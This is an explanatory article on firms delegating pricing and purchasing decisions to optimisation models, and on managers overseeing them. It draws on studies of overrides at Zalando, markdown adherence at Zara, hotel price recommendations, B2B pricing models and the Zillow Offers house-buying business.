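# Delegating business decisions to optimisation models, and the manager's new task of validating them

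## What a firm hands over when a model decides

Firms make many small, repeated decisions, such as what to charge for a coat, how many to reorder and who works on Saturday. Managers or clerks used to make these decisions using a rule of thumb or a spreadsheet. Many firms now let a computer system make them, and the manager's work shifts to setting up the system, checking its output and stepping in when something looks wrong. Some of these systems are ordinary statistical programs of a kind that retailers and airlines have used for years. Others are AI agents, which firms began to deploy in 2025 and 2026. These programs use language models to carry out multi-step tasks through other software.

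### The parts of a delegated decision

A delegated decision has seven parts. The first is data, such as past sales, prices and stock levels. A predictive model uses the data to estimate something the firm does not know, such as how many coats will sell next week at a given price. The objective is the quantity the firm wants as large or as small as possible, such as profit or labour cost. Constraints rule out some actions, such as selling coats the shop does not have. They may also include limits the firm sets for itself, called guardrails, such as a ban on cutting a price by more than a quarter in one week. An optimisation model then compares the remaining actions and selects the one that scores best on the objective. Execution puts the choice into effect, for example by showing the new price on the website. Finally, a person may override the model's decision by replacing it with another.

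Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, also distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They present these terms as their own working vocabulary, and other writers divide the chain differently. They treat the chain as a loop, because every action produces new data for the next prediction. A shop that never charges $100 for a coat, for example, collects no evidence about what would happen if it did.

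### Prediction and optimisation

Business schools distinguish between predictive and prescriptive analytics. As *What is the Best Way to Do Something?* (2025), an introduction to optimisation, explains, predictive analytics produces forecasts, while prescriptive analytics uses mathematical optimisation to make decisions. *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) argues that most data-science projects aim to improve decisions, yet many only solve a forecasting problem. In its example of product recommendation, a model may predict very well which customers will buy an umbrella, but if they would have bought one anyway, showing them umbrellas gains the shop nothing. The shop needs to know how much the recommendation changes what customers buy.

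Pricing has the same difficulty. Suppose a shop has only ever cut coat prices in March, when few people want a coat. Its records will show low prices alongside low sales, and a model that only fits those records could predict that discounts reduce sales. A pricing system needs to predict how much the shop would sell if it set a certain price, which is a question about cause and effect. *Deep Learning based Forecasting* (2023), which describes the forecasting model at the online fashion retailer Zalando, defines the task as predicting demand under a discount that the firm imposes, but leaves a fuller causal treatment to later work. Zalando's newer system for sales events has a cruder safeguard, a built-in rule that a deeper discount can never lower predicted demand.

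### One hundred coats

Suppose a shop has 100 unsold coats at the end of winter and can charge $100, $80 or $60. A clearance dealer will pay $20 for each coat left over. The predictive model supplies the second column of the table, and arithmetic supplies the rest.

| Price | Forecast sales | Receipts from sales | Value of leftover coats | Total receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 30 | $3,000 | $1,400 | $4,400 |
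| $80 | 50 | $4,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| $60 | 90 | $5,400 | $200 | $5,600 |

If the objective is total receipts, the optimisation model selects $60. At that price, each coat sold brings in $40 more than the dealer would pay, so total receipts are $2,000 plus $40 for every coat sold. They equal the $5,000 expected at $80 if 75 coats sell, and below 75 the best price is $80. The forecast of 90 can therefore be up to 15 coats too high before $60 becomes the wrong choice. If only 70 coats sell, the shop takes $4,800 instead of the $5,600 it expected, which is also less than the $5,000 expected at $80. The decision is more sensitive to an error in the middle row. If the model has underestimated sales at $80 by just 11 coats, $80 is the better price.

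A forecast can be right on average and still lead to the wrong price. Suppose the forecast that 90 people will want a coat at $60 averages two equally likely outcomes, 140 in a cold spell and 40 in a mild one. The shop has only 100 coats and clears any leftovers at $20 each, so it takes $6,000 in the cold spell and $3,600 in the mild one, an average of $4,800. If the 50 sales at $80 are dependable, that price brings in $5,000 and is again the better choice. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (Bertsimas and Kallus, 2014) addresses problems of this type, in which the firm must choose while demand is uncertain and it has only indirect evidence about the odds. Many working systems simplify by using a single demand figure for each price.

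Like an error in prediction, a change of objective can change the model's answer, even when the forecast stays the same. Suppose each coat sold costs $20 to pack and deliver, and the shop changes the objective from receipts to receipts less that cost. The totals become $3,800, $4,000 and $3,800, and the model selects $80. If the shop instead cares most about the average price of the coats it sells, perhaps to protect the brand, the model selects $100 and leaves 70 coats unsold.

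Real systems have the same structure. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe how Zalando sets discounts during sales events. For each article the system forecasts sales at every possible discount, caps the forecast at the stock available, and selects the discount with the highest score:

score = long-term profit + α × net merchandise value

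Net merchandise value is the revenue from the event after returns and sales tax. Long-term profit is the profit from the event plus an estimate of what the leftover stock will earn later, which corresponds to the $20 in the coat shop example. Zalando's commercial staff choose the weight α. A higher α produces deeper discounts and more revenue now, but less long-term profit. The coat shop can weight revenue in the same way, by adding α times its receipts from sales to its profit, measured as receipts less delivery cost. Its best price is then $80 when α is zero and $60 once α passes one seventh. Statistics cannot determine the correct α, because α expresses how much future profit the firm will give up for revenue today.

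The figure for leftover stock is as open to doubt as the sales forecast. If the dealer would pay more than $35 a coat, a price of $80 is better than $60. Zalando uses one constant per article as its equivalent figure, taken from a separate weekly system, and Birr and colleagues acknowledge that a better model of long-term profit would help. They also say that the pricing system does not explicitly model uncertainty in demand or the effect of one article's price on the sales of another.

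Optimisation adds a hazard of its own, because a system that picks the highest-scoring option is more likely to pick one whose forecast happens to be too high. Birr and colleagues studied this in a simulated market where they knew the true demand. They trained two forecasting models that differed only in the formula for penalising errors during training and were about equally accurate. They then fed each into the same optimiser and compared the results with the ideal, meaning the result with a perfect forecast. With the first model, the forecast profit contribution (a shorter-term measure of profit) was 115% of the ideal and the realised figure was 93%. With the second, the forecast was 94% and the realised figure 92%. On long-term profit, which the optimiser was maximising, both came within a tenth of a percentage point of the ideal. The first model therefore did little harm to the choice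 of discounts, but a budget based on its forecast would have overestimated profit contribution.

### Recommendation mode and default mode

The coat shop's model has selected a lower price of $60. In recommendation mode, the coats stay at their old price until the manager accepts the new one. In default mode, the price changes at midnight unless she stops it. The data, the forecast and the selected price are the same in both modes, but if she does nothing because she is ill, busy or trusts the system, the price falls only in default mode.

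Recommendation mode is harder to distinguish from default mode at scale. Birr and colleagues call Zalando's system a decision-support tool and say that the company kept people in charge for financial accountability, with room for manual intervention in a shock such as the 2020 pandemic, which fits recommendation mode. But Zalando prices around 600,000 products at any one time, and its staff receive "pricing offers", each a complete list of discounts for a whole assortment, calculated with a different α. A manager who accepts an offer chooses a balance between revenue and profit, but not the price of any particular pair of shoes, which is set much as it would be in default mode. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the actual control over what happens, and here the manager keeps formal authority over each price but has lost some of the real authority.

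### What is left for the manager

Someone still has to choose the objective and set the limits. In the coat shop, choosing the objective means deciding how much weight to give receipts, profit and the brand's standing. A minimum price of $70 would rule out the $60 option and leave $80. If the forecast is right, that would reduce receipts by $600, and the manager has to judge whether the protection is worth that much.

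The forecasts need testing. To test whether sales of the coats at $60 will exceed 75, the shop might try the price in a few branches before applying it everywhere. Exceptions that the data do not cover will also come up, such as a batch with faulty zips or a rival across the road selling everything at half price because it is closing down. The manager also needs to be able to switch the system off, which requires some idea beforehand of what would justify doing so and a way to set prices afterwards.

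Overseeing a pricing model is a different job from choosing the price of a coat. A manager who sets prices by hand draws on what she knows about coats and her customers, and a mistake affects only the coats. When she sets an objective or a guardrail for the model, that one choice governs thousands of prices, most of which she will never see, and any mistake is repeated across all of them. She also needs different skills. An experienced buyer may sense that $60 is too low without knowing whether the model's forecasts usually miss by five coats or by twenty, which she needs to know to decide whether to trust the system next week. Sales results alone can't show whether the model chose well, because a shop that charges $60 and sells 80 coats never finds out how many it would have sold at $80.

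### How firms came to delegate

Operations research, the use of mathematics to plan operations, grew out of military work before and during the Second World War. In 1947 George Dantzig, a mathematician with the US Air Force, devised the simplex method, a procedure for finding the best plan under many constraints. Oil refiners soon used it to decide how to blend petrol. The method produced a plan on paper, which people then carried out.

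Airlines came closer to delegating decisions. After the United States deregulated air fares in 1978, the large carriers built revenue management systems, which forecast how many business travellers would book late on each flight and held back seats for them. The software opened and closed cheap fares as bookings came in, and analysts handled the unusual flights. This practice was hard to reconcile with older views of management. Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, quotes a 1979 IBM training manual, which said that "a computer must never make a management decision" because nobody can hold a computer accountable.

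Machine learning later improved the forecasts and let them draw on a wider range of data, and online retail let a firm change a price without sending anyone to relabel a shelf. Amazon moved demand forecasting, stock ordering and price negotiation to algorithms under an initiative called "hands off the wheel", the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported, citing people familiar with the matter. According to PYMNTS, staff could override the software at first, but the company discouraged changes as the software proved reliable. If that account is right, staff lost control of the decisions gradually, while they still had the means to override them. Suppliers who want a deal with Amazon now often negotiate with a computer portal, according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*.

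AI agents loosen the structure further. In the coat shop, the objective is a formula and there are three possible actions. A firm usually gives an agent its objective in ordinary language, and the agent can take any step its software access permits, so there may be no complete list of actions to check beforehand. In a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders, reported by Fortune (2025), only 6% said their companies fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own. An automation vendor and Amazon's cloud business sponsored the survey.

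### How much firms delegate now

Estimates of the share of decisions that AI makes vary widely with the question and with who answers it. *Rewiring the C-suite* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries and territories, conducted between February and April 2026. On average, the executives estimated that AI makes 25% of operational decisions without human intervention, and they expected 48% by 2030. The study gives price updates, stock allocation and the rerouting of shipments as typical cases. IBM's press release (2026) applies the same percentages only to operational decisions "where consistency and guardrails can be codified", and a quarter of those could be a far smaller share of everything a firm decides.

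These are executives' impressions, published by a firm that sells AI, and the projection for 2030 calls for particular caution. In 2024, nearly half of the chief executives in IBM's annual survey expected growth to be the main purpose of their AI investment by 2026. In 2026, 10% said it was, although IBM had by then changed its definition of advanced AI from generative to agentic systems.

In a European Commission survey of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies from the autumn of 2026, 42% of participating companies said they used AI or "algorithmic management", mostly in a limited and experimental way. The broad definition included systems without AI and tools that only make recommendations, as well as tools that decide, according to RTTNews' *EU Survey Highlights Growing Use Of AI In European Companies* (2026). Full automation was rare, at 2%, though press accounts disagree about what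 the figure counts. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* reports it as a share of decisions. Calea Europeană's *Eurobarometru* reports it as a share of companies and adds that people make the decisions at 90% of companies.

The gap between 25% and 2% comes partly from the size of the firms and partly from the kind of decision, since the European questions dealt largely with organising staff and IBM's with operations in general. Both surveys relied on what companies said about themselves. Neither used the systems' own records, from which one could directly count how often a price or an order took effect before anyone had looked at it.

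## Pricing: how the systems work and when managers' overrides help

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports that managers' overrides made up about 7% of the retailer Zalando's daily prices in the period studied. Those prices brought in about 15% of revenue but only 7% of profit, so the products concerned earned less than half as much profit per euro of sales as the rest. These figures alone do not show that the overrides did harm, because Zalando's managers can only lower prices and often do so when a product is selling worse than expected and stock is piling up. To find out what the same products would have earned without the overrides, the company blocked some of them at random in two experiments. Three of the paper's four authors worked at Zalando.

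### The weekly pricing cycle

A product enters Zalando's shop at full price. Once the company starts to reprice it, a weekly cycle sets its discount, anywhere from 0% to 70%. Zalando uses a separate system for sales events.

The cycle begins with a predictive model that estimates how many units of each product will sell in each country in the coming week at each of 15 discount levels. The data are limited because most products sell few units in any given week, and fashion changes too quickly for a long sales history to build up.

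An optimisation model then chooses one discount from the list for each product in each country. It uses mixed-integer optimisation, a family of methods for problems in which some choices, like these, are all-or-nothing. The model maximises profit while meeting a revenue target and staying within the available stock. Because of the revenue target, it cannot set each product's discount separately. If planned revenue falls short, some products need deeper discounts than would maximise their own profit.

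Zalando's guardrails cap both the discount and the week-to-week change in price. A forecast for a 60% discount on a boot that has never been reduced by more than 20% is largely guesswork, and the optimiser tends to pick discounts whose forecasts are too high. The caps limit the damage from these errors, but they also rule out some deep discounts that would have been profitable.

Category managers see the resulting prices and may override them. Each manager looks after one part of the range, such as men's outdoor sportswear, and knows its trends well. The average category has about 39,000 products, so managers pick the ones where they think they can improve on the algorithm. An override applies the same discount in every country where Zalando sells the product, whereas the algorithm sets a separate discount for each country.

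Pricing managers in each country then approve or reject the overrides in batches that can hold thousands of products. They check whether the overall discount level fits the country's budget and other constraints but don't examine individual prices, so nobody reviews a category manager's decision about a particular boot. The weekly cycle runs in default mode.

### Blocking overrides at random

To limit the risk to its business, Zalando blocked only overrides it expected to do badly in the first experiment. It predicted the profit margin on each product at the algorithm's price and at the manager's price, ranked the overrides by the difference, and took the bottom half. That left 32,897 products in 12 countries. The company sorted them into clusters of similar items and randomly chose clusters in which to block every override. It used clusters because a shopper who finds one black boot too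 expensive may buy another, and the comparison would mislead if the two boots were in different groups. The trial ran for 15 days, during which category managers kept proposing discounts without knowing about it.

The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered the whole range, about 650,000 products in eight countries. This time Zalando blocked all overrides in the treated clusters. Managers had proposed and approved overrides for about 7% of the product and country combinations. The table shows how blocking affected those products, compared with similar products whose overrides went through.

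| Overrides blocked | Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trial: lower-ranked half | +30% | −65% | −60% | +237% |
| Second trial: all | +14% | −39% | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Second trial: lower-ranked half | +14% | −27% | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Second trial: higher-ranked half | +14% | −50% | −51% | −32% |

The price changes are approximate, because Huelden and colleagues estimated them in logarithms. In ordinary percentages, the first is nearer 36%.

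The two trials blocked different overrides, which explains why they seem to disagree about whether blocking is profitable. The first blocked only those that the ranking marked as poor. The second blocked good and bad ones together, and the profit lost on the good ones offset whatever Zalando gained on the bad. In the second trial, blocking raised prices by about 14% in both halves, but customers bought 27% fewer units in the lower half, which held the worse overrides, and 50% fewer in the upper half. The better overrides had therefore cut prices by about as much as the others, but managers had made them on products whose buyers responded much more strongly to a discount.

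The sizes of the profit gains are harder to reconcile. The lower half in the second trial comes from the same part of the ranking as the whole of the first trial, but its profit rose by 11%, compared with 237% in the first. Huelden and colleagues attribute the weak result to a smaller sample. That could explain why the 11% is not statistically significant, but not the gap, since the upper end of the margin of error is only about 30%. The overrides in the first trial were deeper cuts, and the set of countries was different. Much of the gap may also come from how the researchers calculated the percentage.

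### What a 237% rise in profit means

Profit can be negative, so an ordinary percentage change does not always make sense. The researchers used this ratio instead:

relative effect = change in profit caused by blocking ÷ size of the profit without blocking, ignoring any minus sign

If a group of products would have made €100 under the managers' prices, a relative effect of 237% means that blocking raised the profit to €337. If the products would have lost €100, the same effect means that they made €137 instead. If they would have made only €1, a gain of €2.37 also counts as 237%.

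The paper gives no amounts in euros, and one of its footnotes shows how percentages alone can mislead. The researchers split the products in the first trial into a better-ranked and a worse-ranked half. Under the managers' prices, one half would have made a profit and the other a loss. The relative effect was 477% for the better-ranked half and 144% for the worse-ranked half, although the actual gain per product was 58% smaller in the better-ranked half. The better-ranked half had the larger percentage because its baseline was close to zero. The 237% is therefore good evidence that those overrides lost money, but it is not a reliable measure of the size of the loss or an estimate of the potential increase in Zalando's total profit.

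The effect on the whole firm was too small for the second trial to detect. Products with overrides bring in about 7% of profit, so a 13% fall in their profit reduces the total by less than 1%. The optimiser also offset some of the change. When Zalando blocked the overrides, average prices across the whole treated range fell by about 0.3%. The researchers think this was probably because the algorithm was balancing the overall price level.

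A two-week trial can also miss what happens to unsold goods. Suppose the shop with 100 winter coats paid $50 for each. At $80 it sells 50 coats and makes $1,500 on them. At $60 it sells 90 and makes $900. If the trial counts only the coats sold, the higher price looks $600 better. But the shop then has to clear the leftovers at $20 each, losing $30 a coat. Those losses come to $1,500 at the higher price and $300 at the lower one, so overall the shop makes nothing if it charges $80 and $600 if it charges $60.

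Huelden and colleagues do not say how their measure of profit values unsold stock. Blocking overrides cut sales heavily in both trials, so much more stock must have stayed in the warehouse. If Zalando later had to clear it at low prices, the trials overstate the benefit of blocking. Early in a season they could instead understate it, because a boot that does not sell at a discount this week may sell at full price next month. The managers also did not know that the company was ignoring some of their proposals. If it did so permanently, they might stop looking for products that the algorithm had priced badly.

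### Why a manager's price can lose money

Zalando's managers set one discount for all countries, so a correct judgement can lead to a bad price. Suppose the coat shop has a second branch, also with 100 coats but with stronger demand, and the model has priced coats at $80 in both.

| | First branch | Second branch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 in both | $5,000 | $6,800 | $11,800 |
| $60 in both | $5,600 | $6,000 | $11,600 |
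| $60 in the first, $80 in the second | $5,600 | $6,800 | $12,400 |

The manager correctly sees that coats are selling slowly in the first branch and would sell better at $60. A cut there alone would bring in another $600. But her override applies to both branches, and the second was already selling 80 coats at $80. It now sells all 100 for less money in total, and the shop ends up $200 worse off than if she had done nothing.

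The first Zalando trial produced evidence of this. Once the company blocked the overrides, discounts on the same product varied more between countries than in the comparison group. The researchers did not isolate how much of the lost profit came from uniform pricing, which they acknowledge saves managers a great deal of work. Category managers also said in interviews that they sometimes overrode the algorithm because they could not see how it set prices.

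Old habits can have a similar effect. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023), in *Believing in Analytics*, studied clearance sales at Zara, the Spanish fashion chain. Zara used its system in recommendation mode, so the system proposed prices each week for every group of products and one manager for each country made the decisions. In a 2008 pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it gradually elsewhere and expected managers to follow it willingly, because their bonuses rose with revenue.

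In the winter sale of 2010, managers followed 61% of the system's recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% where a franchise partner ran them. The median recommendation was no markdown, but the managers' median decision was a cut of about 20%.

Before the system arrived, managers worked from a weekly stock report. They divided the remaining stock by the current rate of sales, and marked a group down if it would not sell out before the sale ended. They also liked to bring two groups of products to the same price, because Zara's rules then kept the groups together, which left one fewer price to decide each week. The 2010 data fit both habits. Each extra week that the stock would last raised the probability that a manager would deviate from the system's recommendations by about one percentage point. Each additional price group raised it by 2.6 percentage points among managers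 of Zara's own shops. Franchise managers, who set prices separately from one another, were slightly less likely to deviate when they had more prices to set.

A shop can sell all its stock and still earn less than it could have. If the coat shop cut its price to $40 and sold all 100 coats, it would take $4,000, which is $1,600 less than it expects to earn at $60 with ten coats left over. Managers can easily see that a rail is empty, but the lost $1,600 appears only in a forecast. Zara made this worse by modelling the new system's screen on its old stock reports.

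Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca measured how often managers deviated but not what each deviation earned, so some of the markdowns may have been right. The view that most were mistakes rests on the 2008 pilot and on the close match between the deviations and the old rule of thumb.

### Showing managers a number they can use

Zara tried to shift managers' attention from stock to revenue. Starting with the 2011 summer sale, the screen showed revenue from the sale so far divided by the value of the initial stock at regular prices. The system's objective was to maximise this ratio. Displaying it had no significant effect on how often franchise managers followed the recommendations.

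A year later Zara added a benchmark, the manager's own figure for the same products in the same week of the previous year. For example, a manager who couldn't interpret a ratio of 38 on its own could now see that she had reached 42 a year earlier (the figures are invented). Although the optimisation model stayed the same, adherence among franchise managers rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the trend among managers of Zara's own shops.

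Zara made the change everywhere at once, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial. The comparison group was also unusual because it consisted of managers of Zara's own shops, who had helped to design the new screen and had begun to take the ratio into account before it appeared there, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Old Ways of Thinking Cause Managers to Disregard Analytics*. Franchise managers who had followed the system least raised their adherence by 15 points, while those who had followed it most lowered theirs by about 5. Some of that pattern could be drift towards the average, which tends to happen in any group chosen for extreme past results.

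Average adherence stayed below 70% even after both changes. Revenue and adherence both improved between 2010 and 2013, but Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca could not establish how much of the revenue improvement came from higher adherence. Full adherence is not the right target, because a manager who accepts every recommendation adds none of her own knowledge, and the firm could let the system set the prices without her.

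### When changing a price takes effort

The managers at Zara had to make a decision every week, but the manager of a small hotel has many other things to do and doesn't have to change the prices. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) examined nine family-run hotels, with about 50 rooms each, that bought price recommendations from an outside company. The data covered about 14 months and 60,000 bookings. The study used only hotels that were not next door to another client of the same company, to reduce the chance that a shared algorithm was raising prices across the local market.

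The recommended price for a given room and date changed about once a week. The manager changed the actual price about once every 35 days. When she did, she copied the recommendation exactly 84% of the time. Copying it took a single click, while setting a different price meant opening another screen and typing it in.

This creates a conflict between the manager and her adviser, even though both want the hotel to earn more. The hotels pay a fixed fee, but the company advertises the extra revenue that its clients make. Recalculating a price takes the company no effort, but the manager has to spend time acting on it, so the company would like her to update prices more often than is worthwhile for her. It can get her attention by recommending a bigger change than the data justify.

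Garcia and colleagues describe this with a simple model. The best change in price is the sum of three parts:

best change = x + y + z

Here x is what the algorithm can work out from its data, y is what comes to the manager's mind once she looks at the price, such as the hotel's chef being on leave, and z is what she would learn only by thinking the matter through. Looking takes some effort, and thinking it through takes more. The profit she loses grows with the square of the pricing error. The algorithm recommends a change of x/λ, which is accurate if λ equals one and exaggerated if λ is below one.

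Suppose the algorithm's data support a price rise of 10% and the manager has no information to add. If she ignores the recommendation, the price is 10 points too low, which costs 10², or 100, units of profit. If the algorithm recommends 12% and she copies it, the price is 2 points too high, which costs 2², or 4, units. Exaggerating is worth that small loss if it makes her noticeably more likely to act. A recommendation of 20% would be too high, because copying it would leave her as far from the best price as doing nothing. The researchers estimated λ at 0.83 across the nine hotels, which corresponds to exaggerating by a factor of about 1.2, as in the 12% recommendation here.

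They had no access to the algorithm, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers behaved. When managers typed in their own price, they moved it by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation, as though they expected the advice to overshoot. The estimate depends on the model's assumption that managers judged the exaggeration correctly, because managers who wrongly distrusted an accurate algorithm would discount its advice in much the same way.

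If a manager's approval is meant to be a safeguard, it matters when managers copy the algorithm's recommendation. When the recommendation had moved by more than 10%, managers who changed the price copied it 95% of the time. The researchers' explanation is that small changes get attention only from managers with time to spare, who may well think about them, while large changes also get attention from busy managers, who just click to accept. The algorithm's designer then has most of the real authority over the price.

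Garcia and colleagues then used their model to simulate letting the algorithm set the hotels' prices directly. Their baseline was the profit a hotel would lose to wrong prices if it never changed them. The existing arrangement recovered between 1% and 3% of that loss. Full delegation would recover between 4% and 36%, depending on the hotel. About four fifths of the gain would come from changing prices more often, and about a tenth from removing the exaggeration.

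No hotel tried this, so the figures depend on the model being right. By the same estimates, the algorithm's data explain only 4% to 36% of the variation in the best price. The manager could in principle find out the rest and be better informed than the algorithm, but she rarely does because it takes too much of her time. Some companies in the industry offer a compromise, in which the algorithm changes prices by itself within an agreed range and needs approval to go beyond it. Managers would then have to approve the largest changes, but those are the ones for which these managers were most likely to copy the recommended price.

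### A model of each salesperson

Prices in business-to-business sales often depend on a conversation. A salesperson may hear that a customer needs an order by Friday and charge more for it. Karlinsky Shichor (2018), in *Automation, Decision Making and Business to Business Pricing*, tested whether a model could help set such prices at an American aluminium retailer, where sales staff quote a separate price for each order.

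Her model imitated each salesperson rather than looking for the most profitable price. She used each one's past quotes to estimate how the profit margin depended on things such as the cost of the metal, the size of the order, the need for cutting and the identity of the customer. The resulting formula priced a new order the way that salesperson usually would. Researchers have known for decades that such a formula can outperform the expert it copies, because it applies the expert's rules the same way each time, whereas the expert may be tired or distracted.

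In a randomised trial over eight working days, salespeople first entered their own price for each quote. For about 60% of the 2,106 quotes, they then received an email with the price from their own model and could accept it, or keep or adjust the price they had entered. For the remaining quotes, they received a similar email without the model's price, so that any gain could not come merely from looking at the quote a second time.

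Gross profit averaged $103.29 per line of a quote with the model's recommendation and $93.76 without it. Karlinsky Shichor put the gain at about $24,000 over the eight days, or $1.3 million if it lasted a year. The gain came from customers accepting more quotes, while the profit on accepted quotes did not change significantly. This suggests that the model helped mainly where salespeople would have lost the order by asking for too much.

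The result calls for caution because salespeople took up the recommendation, wholly or partly, on only 10% of the lines where they received one. If those lines account for the whole gain, each must have earned about $95 more, which is hard to believe because an average line earned roughly that much altogether. The difference between the groups was also only just statistically significant, so chance may have enlarged it. Seeing the model's price may also have influenced salespeople in ways that the record of acceptances did not capture, although Karlinsky Shichor found no sign that they carried what they learned from one quote to the next. In the published version, *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2024) attribute the gain to reducing biases that make a person's pricing vary over time.

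A simulation on 11,621 other quotes, based on an estimate of how customers respond to price, tested what would happen if the models replaced the salespeople. Letting the models set every price raised expected profit by 5.3% over the salespeople's own prices. The gain was 6.8% when the models priced most orders and the salespeople priced those where they probably knew something the models did not. The salespeople did best on uncommon products and unfamiliar customers, where past quotes offered little guidance. Columbia Business School's summary of the work adds that software could also decide which customers should deal with a person.

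### Telling a useful override from a harmful one

The aluminium retailer and Zalando looked for useful overrides in nearly opposite ways. At the retailer, Karlinsky Shichor compared a salesperson's price with the price from a model of that salesperson's usual pricing. An unusually large gap may mean that the salesperson has learned something about the customer. Zalando trusted a manager's override more when its forecast showed the manager's price doing better than the algorithm's.

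Huelden and colleagues think guardrails explain why Zalando's forecast can favour a manager's price that the optimiser did not choose. The optimiser may have favoured a deeper discount than the weekly limit allowed, while the manager was free to exceed that limit. If so, her judgement gives the company a second reason to trust a forecast that it would not risk acting on alone, even if she knew nothing specific that the forecast lacked. The trials cannot show whether her judgement was necessary, because Zalando did not test loosening the guardrails on those products without asking anyone.

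The same ranking can undervalue a correct override when the manager knows something that the forecast leaves out. She may know, for example, that a boot the model expects to sell well at full price has just gone out of fashion and will soon be unsaleable. The ranking could then place her override near the bottom. Zalando's lower-ranked overrides lost money on average in the first trial, but they could have included a number of correct ones like this. A firm that blocked every low-ranked override would block these too, possibly including the cases where its model was most seriously wrong.

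The reason for an override is therefore a better guide to whether it will help than the manager's seniority or confidence. The model may have no data on facts about a particular case, such as an urgent customer, a faulty batch or a sudden change in fashion. But a manager who overrides a price to follow a general rule, such as "clear all the stock" or "charge the same everywhere", adds no information about that product, and a firm that believed in the rule could write it into the model's objective or constraints. Knowledge of a particular case also helps only if the manager can change the price in a way that fits it. Zalando's managers could know which country had too many boots and still have no way to cut the price there alone.

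## Committing money: trading, buying property and ordering stock

If a pricing system picks a bad discount for a boot, the retailer loses some profit that week and can then change the price. A model that buys things commits the firm for longer, because the firm pays today and learns whether the price was right only when it resells, perhaps six months later. By then the model may have made thousands of purchases with the same error. House owners also turn down offers that look too low and accept those that look generous, so the firm buys more of the houses its model has overvalued than of those it has undervalued.

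### How Zillow Offers priced a house

Zillow, an American property website, started buying houses in 2018. Through a business called Zillow Offers, it made cash offers to owners, then renovated and resold the houses it bought. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, set a target of 5,000 houses a month. He later told investors that the business depended on accurately forecasting house prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021).

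The process began with the Zestimate, Zillow's predictive model of a house's current value. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022) summarises the next steps as described by shareholders who later sued the company. An owner who liked her Zestimate could ask for an offer. Zillow then sent a pricing expert, who adjusted the figure. Other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime, and Zillow based its initial offer on the result. Current and former employees told the press that more than 100 analysts checked the algorithm's figures against sales of similar houses.

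In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate itself as the initial offer in some markets. The shareholders said that this took the pricing expert out of the process. Zillow presented the change as a sign of its confidence in the model.

A price estimate can be accurate enough for a website but too rough to base a purchase on. By Zillow's own figures from March 2022, the Zestimate's median error was 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. Half of the estimates for those other homes were therefore off by more than 6.9%, or $27,600 on a $400,000 house. Zillow wanted its result per house to stay within 2% of breaking even, or $8,000 on the same house. An expert's visit would reduce the error, and errors matter less if they cancel out over thousands of houses, but they do not fully cancel out when owners choose which offers to accept.

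### Why the wrong owners accept

Economists call it adverse selection when one side of a deal knows more than the other and agrees only when the terms suit it. Suppose a model values 300 similar-looking houses at $400,000 each. This is right on average, but 100 of the houses have damp or a noisy neighbour and are worth $380,000, while another 100 are unusually pleasant and worth $420,000. The owners know which kind they have. Some will sell for less than their house is worth because a cash offer spares them months of viewings.

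| True value | Owners with an offer | Accept $400,000 | Accept $420,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $380,000 | 100 | 60 | 80 |
| $400,000 | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| $420,000 | 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Houses bought | | 100 | 170 |
| Average value of houses bought | | $390,000 | $394,000 |
| Total overpayment | | $1.0 million | $4.4 million |

When the firm offers $400,000 per house, it buys 100 houses and overpays by an average of $10,000, even though testing the model on all 300 houses would show an average error of zero. If the firm raises every offer by 5% to get more houses, it buys 70% more, but its total overpayment more than quadruples. Of the additional $3.4 million in overpayment, $2 million goes to the 100 owners who would have sold at the lower price.

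A 5% fee from each seller would more than cover the overpayment at $400,000, but not at $420,000. A 5% rise in house prices before resale would have the same effect. The firm may therefore not notice the problem until the market slows.

Mind Matters (2021), a commentary site, blamed Zillow's losses on algorithms that could not account for everything that owners and estate agents know. This is adverse selection, but neither Zillow's results nor the lawsuit separates its cost from that of other errors. Barton instead said that Zillow could not predict future prices well enough. An owner who knows about the damp in her cellar may have no better idea than Zillow where the market will be in six months.

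An error about the whole market can still affect how much the firm buys. When the model's forecasts are too high everywhere, more owners accept the firm's offers, so the firm buys most when it is overpaying most. A sudden rise in acceptances may mean that customers like the service or that the offers are too high, and the firm cannot tell which from the number of purchases alone.

### What happened in 2021

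According to the shareholders, house prices rose faster in early 2021 than Zillow's models had predicted, so the company's offers were too low to attract enough sellers and it missed its purchasing targets. But it profited from the houses it did buy, making about 5.8% per house in the second quarter, well outside its 2% band. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told an investment conference that rising house prices explained a good part of this profit.

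Zillow was also falling behind its main competitor, Opendoor. *What Went Wrong With Zillow?* (Parker and Putzier, Wall Street Journal, 2021) reported that a senior executive called the situation "code red". Its plan to catch up, Project Ketchup, was to offer well above the market value Zillow's algorithm and analysts had estimated.

The lawsuit alleges that from about June to August 2021 Zillow added "overlays" averaging between 4% and 8% to its offers in all its markets. The court's later summary of the claims, in *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024), describes increases of up to 7%. Purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong consumer demand.

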